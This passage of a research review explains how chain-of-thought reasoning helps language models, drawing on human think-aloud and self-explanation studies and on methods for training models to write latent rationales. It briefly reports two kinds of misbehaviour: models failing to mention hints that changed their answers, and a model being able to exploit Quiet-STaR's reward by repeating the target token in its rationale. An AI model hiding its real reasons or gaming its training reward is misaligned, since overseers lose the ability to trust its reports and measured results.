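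The number of tasks needed depends on the prompt. With two examples per coefficient and no noise, the formula gives a threshold of 3.5 tasks per coefficient. Just below the threshold, halving the shortfall in tasks doubles the best number of steps. With one example for every two coefficients and ten tasks per coefficient, the error levels off at about 56% of its initial value, because reasoning can't supply information that the prompt lacks.

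Takanami and Pehlevan found the same three patterns in small models with softmax attention over 20 steps. The results support the third view, because more steps help or hurt the same design depending on how well it learned a single step. The number of serial steps, the focus of the first view, doesn't distinguish these cases by itself. The theory is a plausible account of long calculations that repeat an imperfect procedure, but it doesn't explain the fruit-counting failures, where Claude Opus 4 was almost always right before it began to reason.

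## Thinking aloud and self-explanation in people

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied whether putting thoughts into words changes how people reason. Saying aloud the thoughts they already have makes almost no difference to how well people solve problems, but having to explain their thinking often helps.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever goes through their minds as they work on a task, and the researcher analyses the transcript, called a protocol. Behaviourists had dismissed such reports as introspection. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that verbal reports are data like any other, provided researchers have a theory of what people can report.

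Their theory uses a standard model of human memory. Short-term memory holds only about four familiar items at a time, and people can reliably report only what has passed through it. Someone who works out 17 × 45 mentally may hold 45 and 7 there, then the carried 3, then 315, and finally 765. But nobody can report how they get from 3 + 4 to 7, because long-term memory supplies the answer in one step. A well-practised procedure typically runs about ten times as fast, and people can't report its intermediate results because these no longer enter short-term memory.

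Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation.

| Level | What people do | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice thoughts that are already in words | Saying the numbers in a mental multiplication | None |
| 2 | Put other thoughts, such as images, into words | Naming the shapes in a picture | Slower, but otherwise the same |
| 3 | Select, infer or add information | Giving a reason for every move in a puzzle | Performance may change |

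Only the first two levels count as thinking aloud. Because people tend to explain themselves when someone is listening, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends a warm-up problem such as 24 × 36. A typical protocol contains fragments like "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". The speaker is multiplying 36 by 4 and then by 20, but never says so. A language model's chain of thought usually reads much more like an explanation to someone else.

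Early experiments mostly agreed with the predictions. In 1973, Karpf had people find the feature, such as size or colour, that distinguished pairs of letters. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while proving theorems in logic with 64 who worked silently. Both groups explored the same possibilities about equally often.

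In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, because small studies that find no difference are weak evidence that none exists. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently. Both thinking aloud and explaining tended to slow people down.

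### Giving reasons

In 1962, Gagné and Smith had people solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles with two to five disks, and told some of them to state a reason for each move. Those people found shorter solutions than the others and later did much better on a six-disk puzzle.

Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment in 1971 with an extra group that had to think of a reason for each move but not say it. This group did as well as the group that gave reasons aloud. Both needed fewer moves than people who weren't asked for reasons, though all three groups took about the same time. The benefit therefore came from working out the reasons, not from saying them aloud. Ericsson and Simon note that people who had to give reasons may have tried out more moves in their heads before touching the disks.

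An ordinary transformer would benefit much less from silent reasons, because it has to write down an intermediate result before its first layers can use it. People can hold the result in short-term memory and start their next thought from it without saying it aloud. The nearest human equivalent of a scratchpad is probably pencil and paper, which can hold far more than the four items that fit in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon report that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their thinking, because they can criticise and revise what they write.

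People's reports also have limits as evidence about their reasoning. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson found that people were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced their behaviour. Ericsson and Simon attribute such errors to people being asked about things they never attended to, so that they have to infer an answer. Language models likewise fail to mention hints that changed their answers, but the cause may be different.

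### The self-explanation effect

Researchers use thinking aloud to study how people solve a problem, and they study self-explanation to find out what people learn from explaining material to themselves. In the best-known early study of self-explanation, *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight students work through part of a physics textbook, including three worked examples. In one example, a block hangs from a knot where three strings meet. The solution treats the knot as "the body" without saying why. The reader has to work out that all three strings pull on the knot and that their forces must cancel because the knot isn't moving.

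The students said what they understood after each line of an example and later solved 19 problems. The researchers then divided the students by score into two groups of four.

| Average per student | Better solvers | Weaker solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 82% | 46% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Comments on their own understanding, per example | 20.1 | 7.3 |

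About a third of the better solvers' explanations drew on Newton's laws, while the weaker solvers hardly ever mentioned them. Both groups had described the laws equally well before they studied the examples, so they differed in whether they used this knowledge. But the study had only eight students, and the researchers did not ask one half to explain more than the other, so the better solvers may have explained more because they were more able or more interested.

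Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, tested whether asking pupils to explain a text helps them understand it. They gave 24 pupils aged about 13 or 14 a text of 101 sentences on the human circulatory system. Fourteen pupils explained each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the text twice. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points for those who explained and 22 points for those who reread. On the questions that required the most inference, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

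Rereading was supposed to make the study times equal, but the pupils who explained took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour and 6 minutes for the others. The researchers also asked the pupils who explained directly what 22 parts of the system are for, which may have drawn their attention to useful questions. Some of the difference between the groups could come from the extra time and these hints.

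Later research has confirmed the effect with many more learners. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, presents a meta-analysis of 69 comparisons involving 5,917 participants, first published with colleagues in 2018. Prompts to self-explain raised learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a typical learner above about 71% of those without prompts.

The effect varies with the task. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists Bisra's average effects as 0.79 for studying a text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples, the task used in the original study. In mathematics, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr's *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (2017) found small to moderate gains on tests given straight after the lesson, but much less evidence of gains in ordinary classrooms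 or after a delay.

### Filling gaps and repairing misunderstandings

One proposed mechanism is that learners fill gaps in the text. The biology text gave the function of only 11 of the 22 parts of the circulatory system. It described the septum as dividing the heart lengthwise, with the right side pumping blood to the lungs and the left side pumping it to the rest of the body. One pupil inferred that the septum is like a wall that keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing. With that inference, a learner can explain why a hole in the septum would make oxygen delivery less efficient.

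When asked, the pupils correctly gave 85% of the functions stated in the text and 73% of those it left out. Chi and colleagues argue that spelling out every relation would make textbooks absurdly long.

The other proposed mechanism is that learners repair their own understanding. One pupil at first believed that the heart cleans the blood and replenishes it with oxygen, which is the job of the lungs. Such a mistake can be hard to notice because it fits much of what the pupil knows, including that blood leaves the heart in arteries and returns in veins. Explaining a sentence about the lungs may expose the mistake. Bisra reports that about two thirds of the pupils who explained the text replaced a flawed picture of the circulation with the correct one.

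Both mechanisms involve connecting pieces of information. In the 1994 study, 41% of the explanations combined the current sentence with earlier ones, and at least 30% combined it with common sense or background knowledge. The four pupils who explained most made an average of 17 links between different topics in the text, such as the structure of the heart and the blood vessels, while the four who explained least averaged three. Making such connections resembles the second view of chain of thought, particularly if human experience has locality too, as Prystawski and colleagues suggest.

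People also seem to benefit from producing an explanation themselves. In Bisra's meta-analysis, learners who explained the material did 0.35 standard deviations better than learners who received an explanation. Language models can benefit a lot from text they didn't write, such as the start of a stronger model's reasoning. For a model answering a question, having useful text in the context may matter more than having produced it.

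### When words get in the way

Describing something can make people worse at recognising it, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In the original experiments, published in 1990, people watched a video of a robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from a set of photographs. Those who had spent five minutes describing the robber's face chose correctly less often. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), the difference was 22 to 25 percentage points. When 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the description straight after the video, the difference was 4 points. When the description came later, as in the original experiments, the effect was close to its original size.

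Verbal overshadowing is compatible with the findings on thinking aloud, because the participants had to describe every facial feature in detail, including any they wouldn't otherwise have thought about. Descriptions can also improve visual memory. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people recognised scenes much better after describing them. This may be because scenes contain more objects that words can distinguish, while many faces fit the same description.

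Thinking aloud may hinder people on insight problems, which they tend to solve by suddenly seeing them differently. An example is working out how a dealer knows that a coin dated 544 BC is a fake. The answer is that nobody at the time could have known how many years remained until the birth of Christ. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that people solved fewer insight problems when they had to verbalise their thoughts, but that verbalising made little difference on ordinary problems. Later attempts to reproduce this result have had mixed success.

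In 2024, Liu and colleagues used such findings to predict where chain-of-thought prompting would make language models worse. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three tasks on which verbal reasoning lowered the performance of both people and models:

- **Artificial grammars:** judging whether strings of letters follow hidden rules, after seeing examples that do.
- **Faces:** recognising a face among others that fit a similar description.
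- **Exceptions:** learning labels that mostly follow a rule but have some exceptions.

On artificial grammars, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In all three tasks, any rule or description that is easy to put into words leaves out something important. A model that writes out its reasoning may base its answer mostly on what it can put into words.

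Liu and colleagues also tested three tasks on which deliberation hurts people but had mixed effects on models. One was choosing between apartments with many features. People can't keep all the features in short-term memory, while a model can attend to the whole list. Human failures therefore help predict model failures only when their cause also applies to models.

Reasoning can also improve a model by weakening a learned association. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how strongly models associate social groups with stereotypes. Reasoning reduced this bias by up to 91% in some settings, although the effect varied between models and kinds of bias. The study started from the idea that such associations may depend on the same implicit learning as knowledge of artificial grammars.

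Reasoning seems to harm performance only on particular kinds of question. In *BrainBench*, extended reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant, but hurt them on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, where their first answer was sometimes right. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models on its questions.

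### Response times and the length of reasoning

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that problems on which reasoning models wrote more tokens before answering also tended to take people longer. This was true both within and between the seven kinds of reasoning task they tested. Arithmetic took the fewest tokens and the least time, and puzzles about finding the rule behind coloured grids took the most of both.

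People can take longer to answer a long question simply because it takes longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested the ability to find the best explanation for something, and found that question length correlated with response time at 0.67. After statistically controlling for length, it found that the number of reasoning tokens was still related to response time, and for GPT-OSS-120B this relation was highly significant.

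These correlations show that token counts are a reasonable measure of how hard a problem is for people. They are much weaker evidence that people and models solve the problem in the same way, because even two people can both take longer on a harder multiplication while using different methods.

A person can pause between two words and think several thoughts silently, but an ordinary language model has to write another token to think further. The tokens it writes are therefore part of its thinking, whereas people's speech mostly reports thoughts they would have had anyway. So a chain of thought could help a model even though thinking aloud has no effect in people.

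Explaining something to oneself can have lasting benefits. The pupils who studied the circulatory system remembered what they had learned for at least a week, and the people who gave reasons while solving the Tower of Hanoi did better on a later puzzle without having to give reasons again. A language model's weights, however, do not change as it writes an answer. Its explanation can improve the rest of that answer, but does not affect later conversations unless someone supplies the text again or uses it for training. In this respect, self-explanation is more like training a model on intermediate steps, the subject of the third view, than letting a trained model write them.

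## How much reasoning ordinary text contains

A mathematician may spend an hour thinking between two sentences of a proof and a few seconds on each of the next ten. The finished page doesn't show this difference, and a model trained to predict the page uses the same number of layers for every token. If the model predicts the sentence after the hour of thought better when it first writes some intermediate steps, then the page omits something that helps predict that sentence.

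A text may be missing an inference rather than a fact. The model generates its reasoning steps from the earlier text, so apart from anything introduced by chance, they contain only information that was already in that text or in the model's weights. The steps help because they spell out a consequence that the model couldn't work out in one pass.

Take the claim that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1. A textbook might prove it in one line:

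n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2)

Both factors are greater than 1, so the proof is complete. Anyone can check the line by multiplying out the brackets, but it doesn't show how to find the factors. One way is to add and subtract 4n². This gives (n² + 2)² − (2n)², and a difference of two squares always factors. Another way is to try small numbers: 20 = 2 × 10, 85 = 5 × 17, 260 = 10 × 26 and 629 = 17 × 37. Each of these factors is one more than a square, which suggests (n − 1)² + 1 and (n + 1)² + 1.

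A model that hasn't memorised this identity has to produce the first factor straight after the equals sign. The second factor is easier to predict because it follows from the first by division. If either derivation came before the line, both factors would be easy to predict.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies this argument to the whole web and describes human-written text as a compressed form of the thinking behind it. How much of that thinking is missing depends on what people publish.

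### Checking and backtracking in web text

Only a small part of the web is about mathematics, an obvious place to look for written reasoning. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to label 23.6 billion web documents by subject, and less than 0.5% were about mathematics.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, searched mathematical web pages for four behaviours. The table shows how each might look in an attempt to factor n⁴ + 4.

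| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking | For n = 3, the factors are 5 and 17, and 3⁴ + 4 is indeed 85. |
| Backtracking | (n² − 2)² + 4n² is a sum of squares, which doesn't help, so try (n² + 2)² instead. |
| Setting a subgoal | First find a square that differs from n⁴ + 4 by another square. |
| Working backwards | To get two factors, we want the form a² − b². |

Researchers used the model Qwen2.5-32B to count reasoning behaviours, including checking and backtracking, in 200,000 random documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. Checking and backtracking were infrequent even there. The writers had presumably made mistakes and corrected them, but removed the failed attempts before publishing.

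*OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a search of general web text for long passages of reasoning like those that reasoning models write. A simple classifier picked out the closest matches, but the ones the researchers read didn't resemble such reasoning. They concluded that the web doesn't contain large amounts of it.

Some sources contain much more reasoning than others. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) found about 12 times as much content with analytical reasoning in German PDF files as in a large collection of German web pages. A language model labeled the content, and the researchers tested its accuracy against another model's labels rather than people's.

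Automatic labels of reasoning can be badly wrong. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models with human experts at recognising when a solution revises an earlier step. The experts' labels showed the share of sentences with revisions rising from 1.3% to 15.9% during a model's training, while labels from one of the two judging models showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. The comparison covered only 60 sentences, all written by a model, but it is a reason to treat automatic counts of checking and backtracking as rough.

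### Adding the behaviours to the training text

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether these behaviours affect what a model can learn later. They used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters each, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviours much more often before training.

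The researchers then built two sets of text, each with 8.3 million tokens, from mathematical web pages. One came from pages that contained the behaviours and the other from pages with little sign of them. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote every page as a question, a train of thought and an answer. Llama did about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set and the same reinforcement learning, but it improved little when the second set was used instead.

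This is good evidence that text with these behaviours prepares a model for reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about the value of the original pages, because the rewriting instructions explicitly asked for the behaviours in the first set but not in the second. Qwen2.5-32B may therefore have added some of the checking and backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviours. Llama later improved just as much when all the solutions were wrong, but fine-tuning it on placeholder tokens of the same length brought no improvement. How the solutions were worked out apparently mattered more than whether they were correct, as in Misra and colleagues' experiment with wrong sums.

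### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. Kou and colleagues measured how often the word appeared in answers to mathematics problems from OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. After the main stage of pretraining, the model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After the next stage, which included examples of long reasoning, the rate rose to 4.03. Those examples probably caused the increase, although other parts of the training data changed at the same time. The earlier version also solved almost none of the problems, so it may have had little occasion to reconsider a step.

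Models can improve a great deal without writing "wait". The study covered 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" remained rare in 17 of the cases, and similar phrases such as "hold on" did not take its place. Counting expressions of hesitation may therefore understate how much useful reasoning a model has learned from ordinary text.

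*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, gives more direct evidence of this. The researchers took 40 versions of OLMo-2, a model trained on ordinary web text, from different points in its pretraining. They gave each version chains of thought with deliberate errors, followed by the word "Wait". One version continued with "we forgot the cow!" and then gave a new answer. Across six sets of tasks, the models overcame at least one inserted error in 231 of 240 combinations of version and task set, and at least one of their own errors in 154. A standard of one success is easy to meet, but the models generally corrected more inserted errors as pretraining went on.

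Models that have only been pretrained rarely reconsider their own work unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that one such model did so in about 0.6% of cases on a set of mathematics problems. Models evidently learn something about recognising mistakes from ordinary text, but much less about when to look for them.

### Which documents influence an answer

The most direct way to find out whether a model's reasoning depends on a document would be to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers. This is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead estimated the effect of each document x with an influence function:

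I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L is its error on the document. The negative gradient, −∇L, is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. H describes how the error on all the training data curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of that movement on f, the log-probability of the model's answer. A high score means that counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely.

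They calculated these scores for 5 million passages from the pretraining data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved doing short calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

For factual questions, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The researchers found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in less influential passages, so the answers weren't simply missing from the data.

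The influential passages often explained a procedure. A page with the slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), can help with any pair of points. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or code, were among the 100 most influential passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A passage that influenced one question also tended to influence others of the same type. Most of this correlation seemed to come from the shared procedure, but some came from the layout of the steps, which fits the fourth view. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied ten times as many of the most influential passages as its share of the data would predict.

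The 5 million passages contained about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so passages outside the sample might contain the answers and have more influence. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their method also ignores fine-tuning and treats the attention heads as fixed. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies a similar method to fine-tuning data and finds that exploratory steps in long chains of thought consistently improve performance.

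### Steps that help the model and steps the author took

Written steps can help a model predict a sentence even if the writer never went through them. Either derivation of the factors of n⁴ + 4 would help a model, but whoever wrote the proof may instead have remembered the identity, which is well known, or copied it from another book.

A crime writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. A model that reasons from the clues to the murderer may still predict the last chapter better, even though the writer worked in the opposite direction.

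The amount of reasoning missing from a text also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra directly answers many questions for which earlier models needed written steps, so fewer of the steps that could be added to a page would help it predict the text.

Even when authors did think something through, they may not have done so in words. A geometer may see from a diagram that two triangles match, and an experienced programmer may choose the right loop out of habit. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests that people can't report the intermediate results of a well-practised procedure. Other steps are missing because writer and reader share the knowledge. The biology text that Chi and colleagues used left out many functions that pupils could infer, and its author may never have thought about them while writing.

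The time an author spent on a sentence is a poor guide to how much writing out reasoning steps will help a model predict it. The author can gain new information during a long pause. If a chemist runs an experiment between writing two sentences, a model can't work out the result reported in the second by reasoning from the first. The name of a minor character in a novel may also be hard to predict, even though the author chose it in a moment.

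### Learning the steps from separate texts

A model can learn the parts of a line of thought from text that rarely shows the whole. One page may explain how to complete a square, and another that a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). A model that has learned both can write n⁴ + 4 as (n² + 2)² − (2n)² and then factor it, even if it has never seen the two steps together. This resembles the second view, in which models link separately learned facts, except that here they link procedures. It also fits the finding that pages explaining a general method had more influence than pages containing the answer.

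Choosing the right step is hard to learn from finished proofs because they leave out failed attempts. For example, someone trying to factor n⁴ + 4 might complete the square with the wrong sign and get (n² − 2)² + 4n², which is correct but doesn't help with the factoring. The finished proof includes the successful choice but not the reason for rejecting the others. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for this, because the model makes its own attempts. Developers can also train a model to generate the reasoning that a text leaves out.

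## Training models to write the reasoning that text leaves out

Most authors never wrote down the reasoning behind their text, so nobody can collect it. Several research groups have instead trained models to generate latent rationales, meaning reasoning that is missing from a text but helps the model predict it. A rationale can be judged by how much it improves prediction of the existing text, so this training can use pages for which nobody has written questions or solutions.

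### Missing reasoning as a hidden variable

In statistics, a latent variable is something that affects the data but doesn't appear in it. Let x be the next stretch of a text and z a rationale that could come before it. If the model writes a rationale first, the probability it gives to the real text is

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z)

The sum runs over all possible rationales z, where p(z) is the probability that the model writes z and p(x|z) is the probability of the real text x given z. All these probabilities also depend on the earlier text, which the formula omits. Training can raise p(x) by making helpful rationales more common or by making the model better at using them.

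Suppose a model is reading the proof that n⁴ + 4 is never prime for whole numbers n greater than 1, and has reached the equals sign. Without writing a rationale first, it gives the first factor in the proof, n² + 2n + 2, a probability of 2%. Suppose also that it can write only three rationales. All the numbers are invented.

| Rationale | p(z) | p(x\|z) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract 4n² to get a difference of two squares | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
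| Complete the square with the wrong sign | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Remark that the expression is a polynomial | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.193, so writing a rationale raises the probability of the real factor from 2% to 19.3%, even though the model writes the helpful rationale only a fifth of the time. If training raises that share to 60% and leaves 20% for each of the others, the probability rises to 54.6%.

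Real models can write far too many rationales to add up. Researchers therefore work with a lower bound on the same quantity, called the variational lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The new distribution, q(z|x), generates rationales conditioned on x, the text they should explain. The first term is the average log-probability of the text given one of these rationales, so it is high when the rationales help predict the text. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the model's distribution over rationales without x. Without this penalty, q could copy the text into the rationale. The copy would predict the text perfectly, but the model would almost never generate it without x.

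In the example, suppose q always proposes the difference of two squares. The first term is then log 0.9 and the penalty is log(1/0.2), so the bound is log 0.18, slightly below the true value of log 0.193. The bound is exact when q proposes each rationale with probability proportional to its product in the table, so it chooses the difference of two squares 93% of the time.

### Questions with known answers

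The simplest case is a question with a known answer, where x is just the answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt with a few worked examples. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the rationales that led to the correct answer.
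3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt reveals the answer, and the model tries to write a rationale that leads to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the successful rationales, with the hints removed, and use the result in the next round.

Without the third step, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet solve. The hint lets it sample rationales from q(z|x) instead of p(z).

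The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A version of GPT-3 30 times as large as GPT-J scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers only. No stronger model wrote GPT-J's rationales, so the gain can't have come from one. The best GSM8K result came after 46 rounds of training, which took a lot of computation.

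A correct answer is weak evidence that the rationale is sound, particularly when guessing succeeds a fifth of the time. Some of the rationales only asserted that the correct option fitted the question. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists many successors to the method, including one that also learns from the wrong solutions by training a verifier.

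### Rationales written with the text in view

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* extends the idea from answers to whole web pages. The researchers split mathematical pages into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to generate the background knowledge and reasoning that could lead from the earlier text to that chunk. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages and the generated text together.

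Each rationale was placed before or after its chunk at random, with equal probability. The first order taught TinyLlama to write a rationale and then predict the text, while the second taught the same model to serve as q by proposing a rationale for text it had already seen.

Each model had a training budget of 8 billion tokens. All but one used the same 480 million tokens of original text, either repeated or rewritten. MATH is the set of competition problems mentioned earlier.

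| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Pages with rationales | 25.4 | 33.6 |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so they help control for the benefit of using a stronger model. Training on paraphrases with added reasoning produced 69% of the gain over training on repeated pages for MATH and 55% for GSM8K. Much of the improvement therefore came from including GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in the training text, whatever its form.

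The rest of the gain depended on how the model reasoned during the test. TinyLlama normally wrote its steps between the markers that had enclosed the rationales in training. When the researchers made it reason in ordinary text instead, its scores fell to 20.3% and 23.0%, little better than with paraphrases. The model may have learned to reason well only between the markers.

The researchers also tested whether TinyLlama could take over the writing. They first trained it on a smaller set of pages with GPT-4o-mini's rationales. It then proposed four rationales for each chunk of a larger set and calculated a weight for each one:

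w = p(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x)

The researchers kept one of the four rationales, chosen at random in proportion to their weights. The weight is higher for a rationale that predicts the text well and that the model could have written before seeing that text. Suppose that when the model can see the next line, it proposes a derivation 60% of the time and a copy of the line 30% of the time. Without seeing the line, it would have written the derivation 20% of the time and the copy 0.1% of the time. If the line has a probability of 90% after the derivation and 100% after the copy, the weights are 0.3 and about 0.003. The derivation gets 90 times the weight, although the copy predicts the line better.

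A fresh copy of TinyLlama then trained on the pages with the selected rationales and wrote the rationales for the next round. Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off. The model outperformed one trained on the original pages for the same number of tokens, though this comparison leaves out the compute used to write the rationales. Choosing among more proposed rationales, up to eight, gave better results. GSM8K accuracy declined over the rounds when the model had only examples in the prompt, perhaps because training on so much mathematical text weakened its understanding of everyday language. The stronger model had less influence here, but GPT-4o-mini still wrote the first rationales.

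Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. They had an already trained model read each document and write out how an expert might think about it, then joined the document and this reasoning into one training example. The reasoning comes after the document, so it can't help the model being trained predict that document. Any benefit must come from learning to predict the reasoning.

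Two models with 8 billion parameters were each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on ordinary documents scored 19.2% on GSM8K and 9.1% on MATH. The model trained on documents with added reasoning scored 50.1% and 21.8%, although its training data covered only about a third as many documents. The difference grew after both models were trained further on 350,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the first model then scored 33.8% and the second 82.4%.

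The explanations came from Qwen3-8B, which could already reason well. Producing the training data took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Wang and colleagues point out that their model did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 150 times as many tokens, but this comparison leaves out the text and computation used to train Qwen3-8B.

The ability of the model that writes the explanations seems to matter less than one might expect. In a test that continued the training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, explanations from a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked better on most benchmarks than those from a 7-billion-parameter model. However, both of these models had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the benefit could still come from R1's reasoning.

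*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) combines imitation learning with reinforcement learning. A teacher model inserts rationales into pretraining text, and a second model learns to predict both the text and the rationales. Reinforcement learning then trains the second model to write its own rationales before it predicts the next stretch of text.

### Rationales written before the text

A model that writes its rationale before seeing the next words can't copy those words into the rationale. If its first rationales are occasionally useful, the model can also learn without a teacher, because reinforcement learning can make useful ones more likely.

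Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, had Mistral 7B write short rationales after every token of a web page. Each token goes through three stages:

1. The model writes several rationales, each between two special markers whose meaning it learns in training.
2. A small added network decides how much the prediction made after the rationale should count relative to the direct prediction. This limits the damage early on, when most rationales are useless.
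3. The reward for a rationale is the log-probability of the next few real tokens, compared with the average for all the rationales at that position. Training strengthens the rationales that beat the average.

In the factoring example, only the rationale about the difference of two squares would beat the average. The researchers look several tokens ahead because a rationale should help predict the text that follows, not just its first word. A pause token is the limiting case in which the whole rationale is one fixed token.

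Writing the rationales one position at a time would be extremely slow, so a modified attention pattern lets each pass add a token to the rationale at every position while keeping the rationales separate. This still takes a lot of computation. With 16-token rationales, a 256-token passage needs over 4,000 additional tokens for one rationale per position. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) proposes further training in stages to produce a model that predicts the next token without writing a rationale.

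After training on mathematical web pages, Mistral's direct accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, though it had not been trained on either. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer rationales helped more. The rationales also improved ordinary chains of thought. On 128 GSM8K problems, the majority answer from eight chains was correct 47.7% of the time, up from 40.6%.

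Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, replaced the graded reward with a binary one. The model writes a long rationale and then predicts the next token, and the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the real text and 0 if it doesn't. They argue that a model can exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token in the rationale. But a model that hasn't seen the token would have to guess it, and the binary reward also rewards lucky guesses.

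The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The text consisted of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, and a smaller model selected the tokens that were hard to predict. The larger model made eight attempts to predict each of these tokens, for a total of at least two million attempts over the 1,000 training steps.

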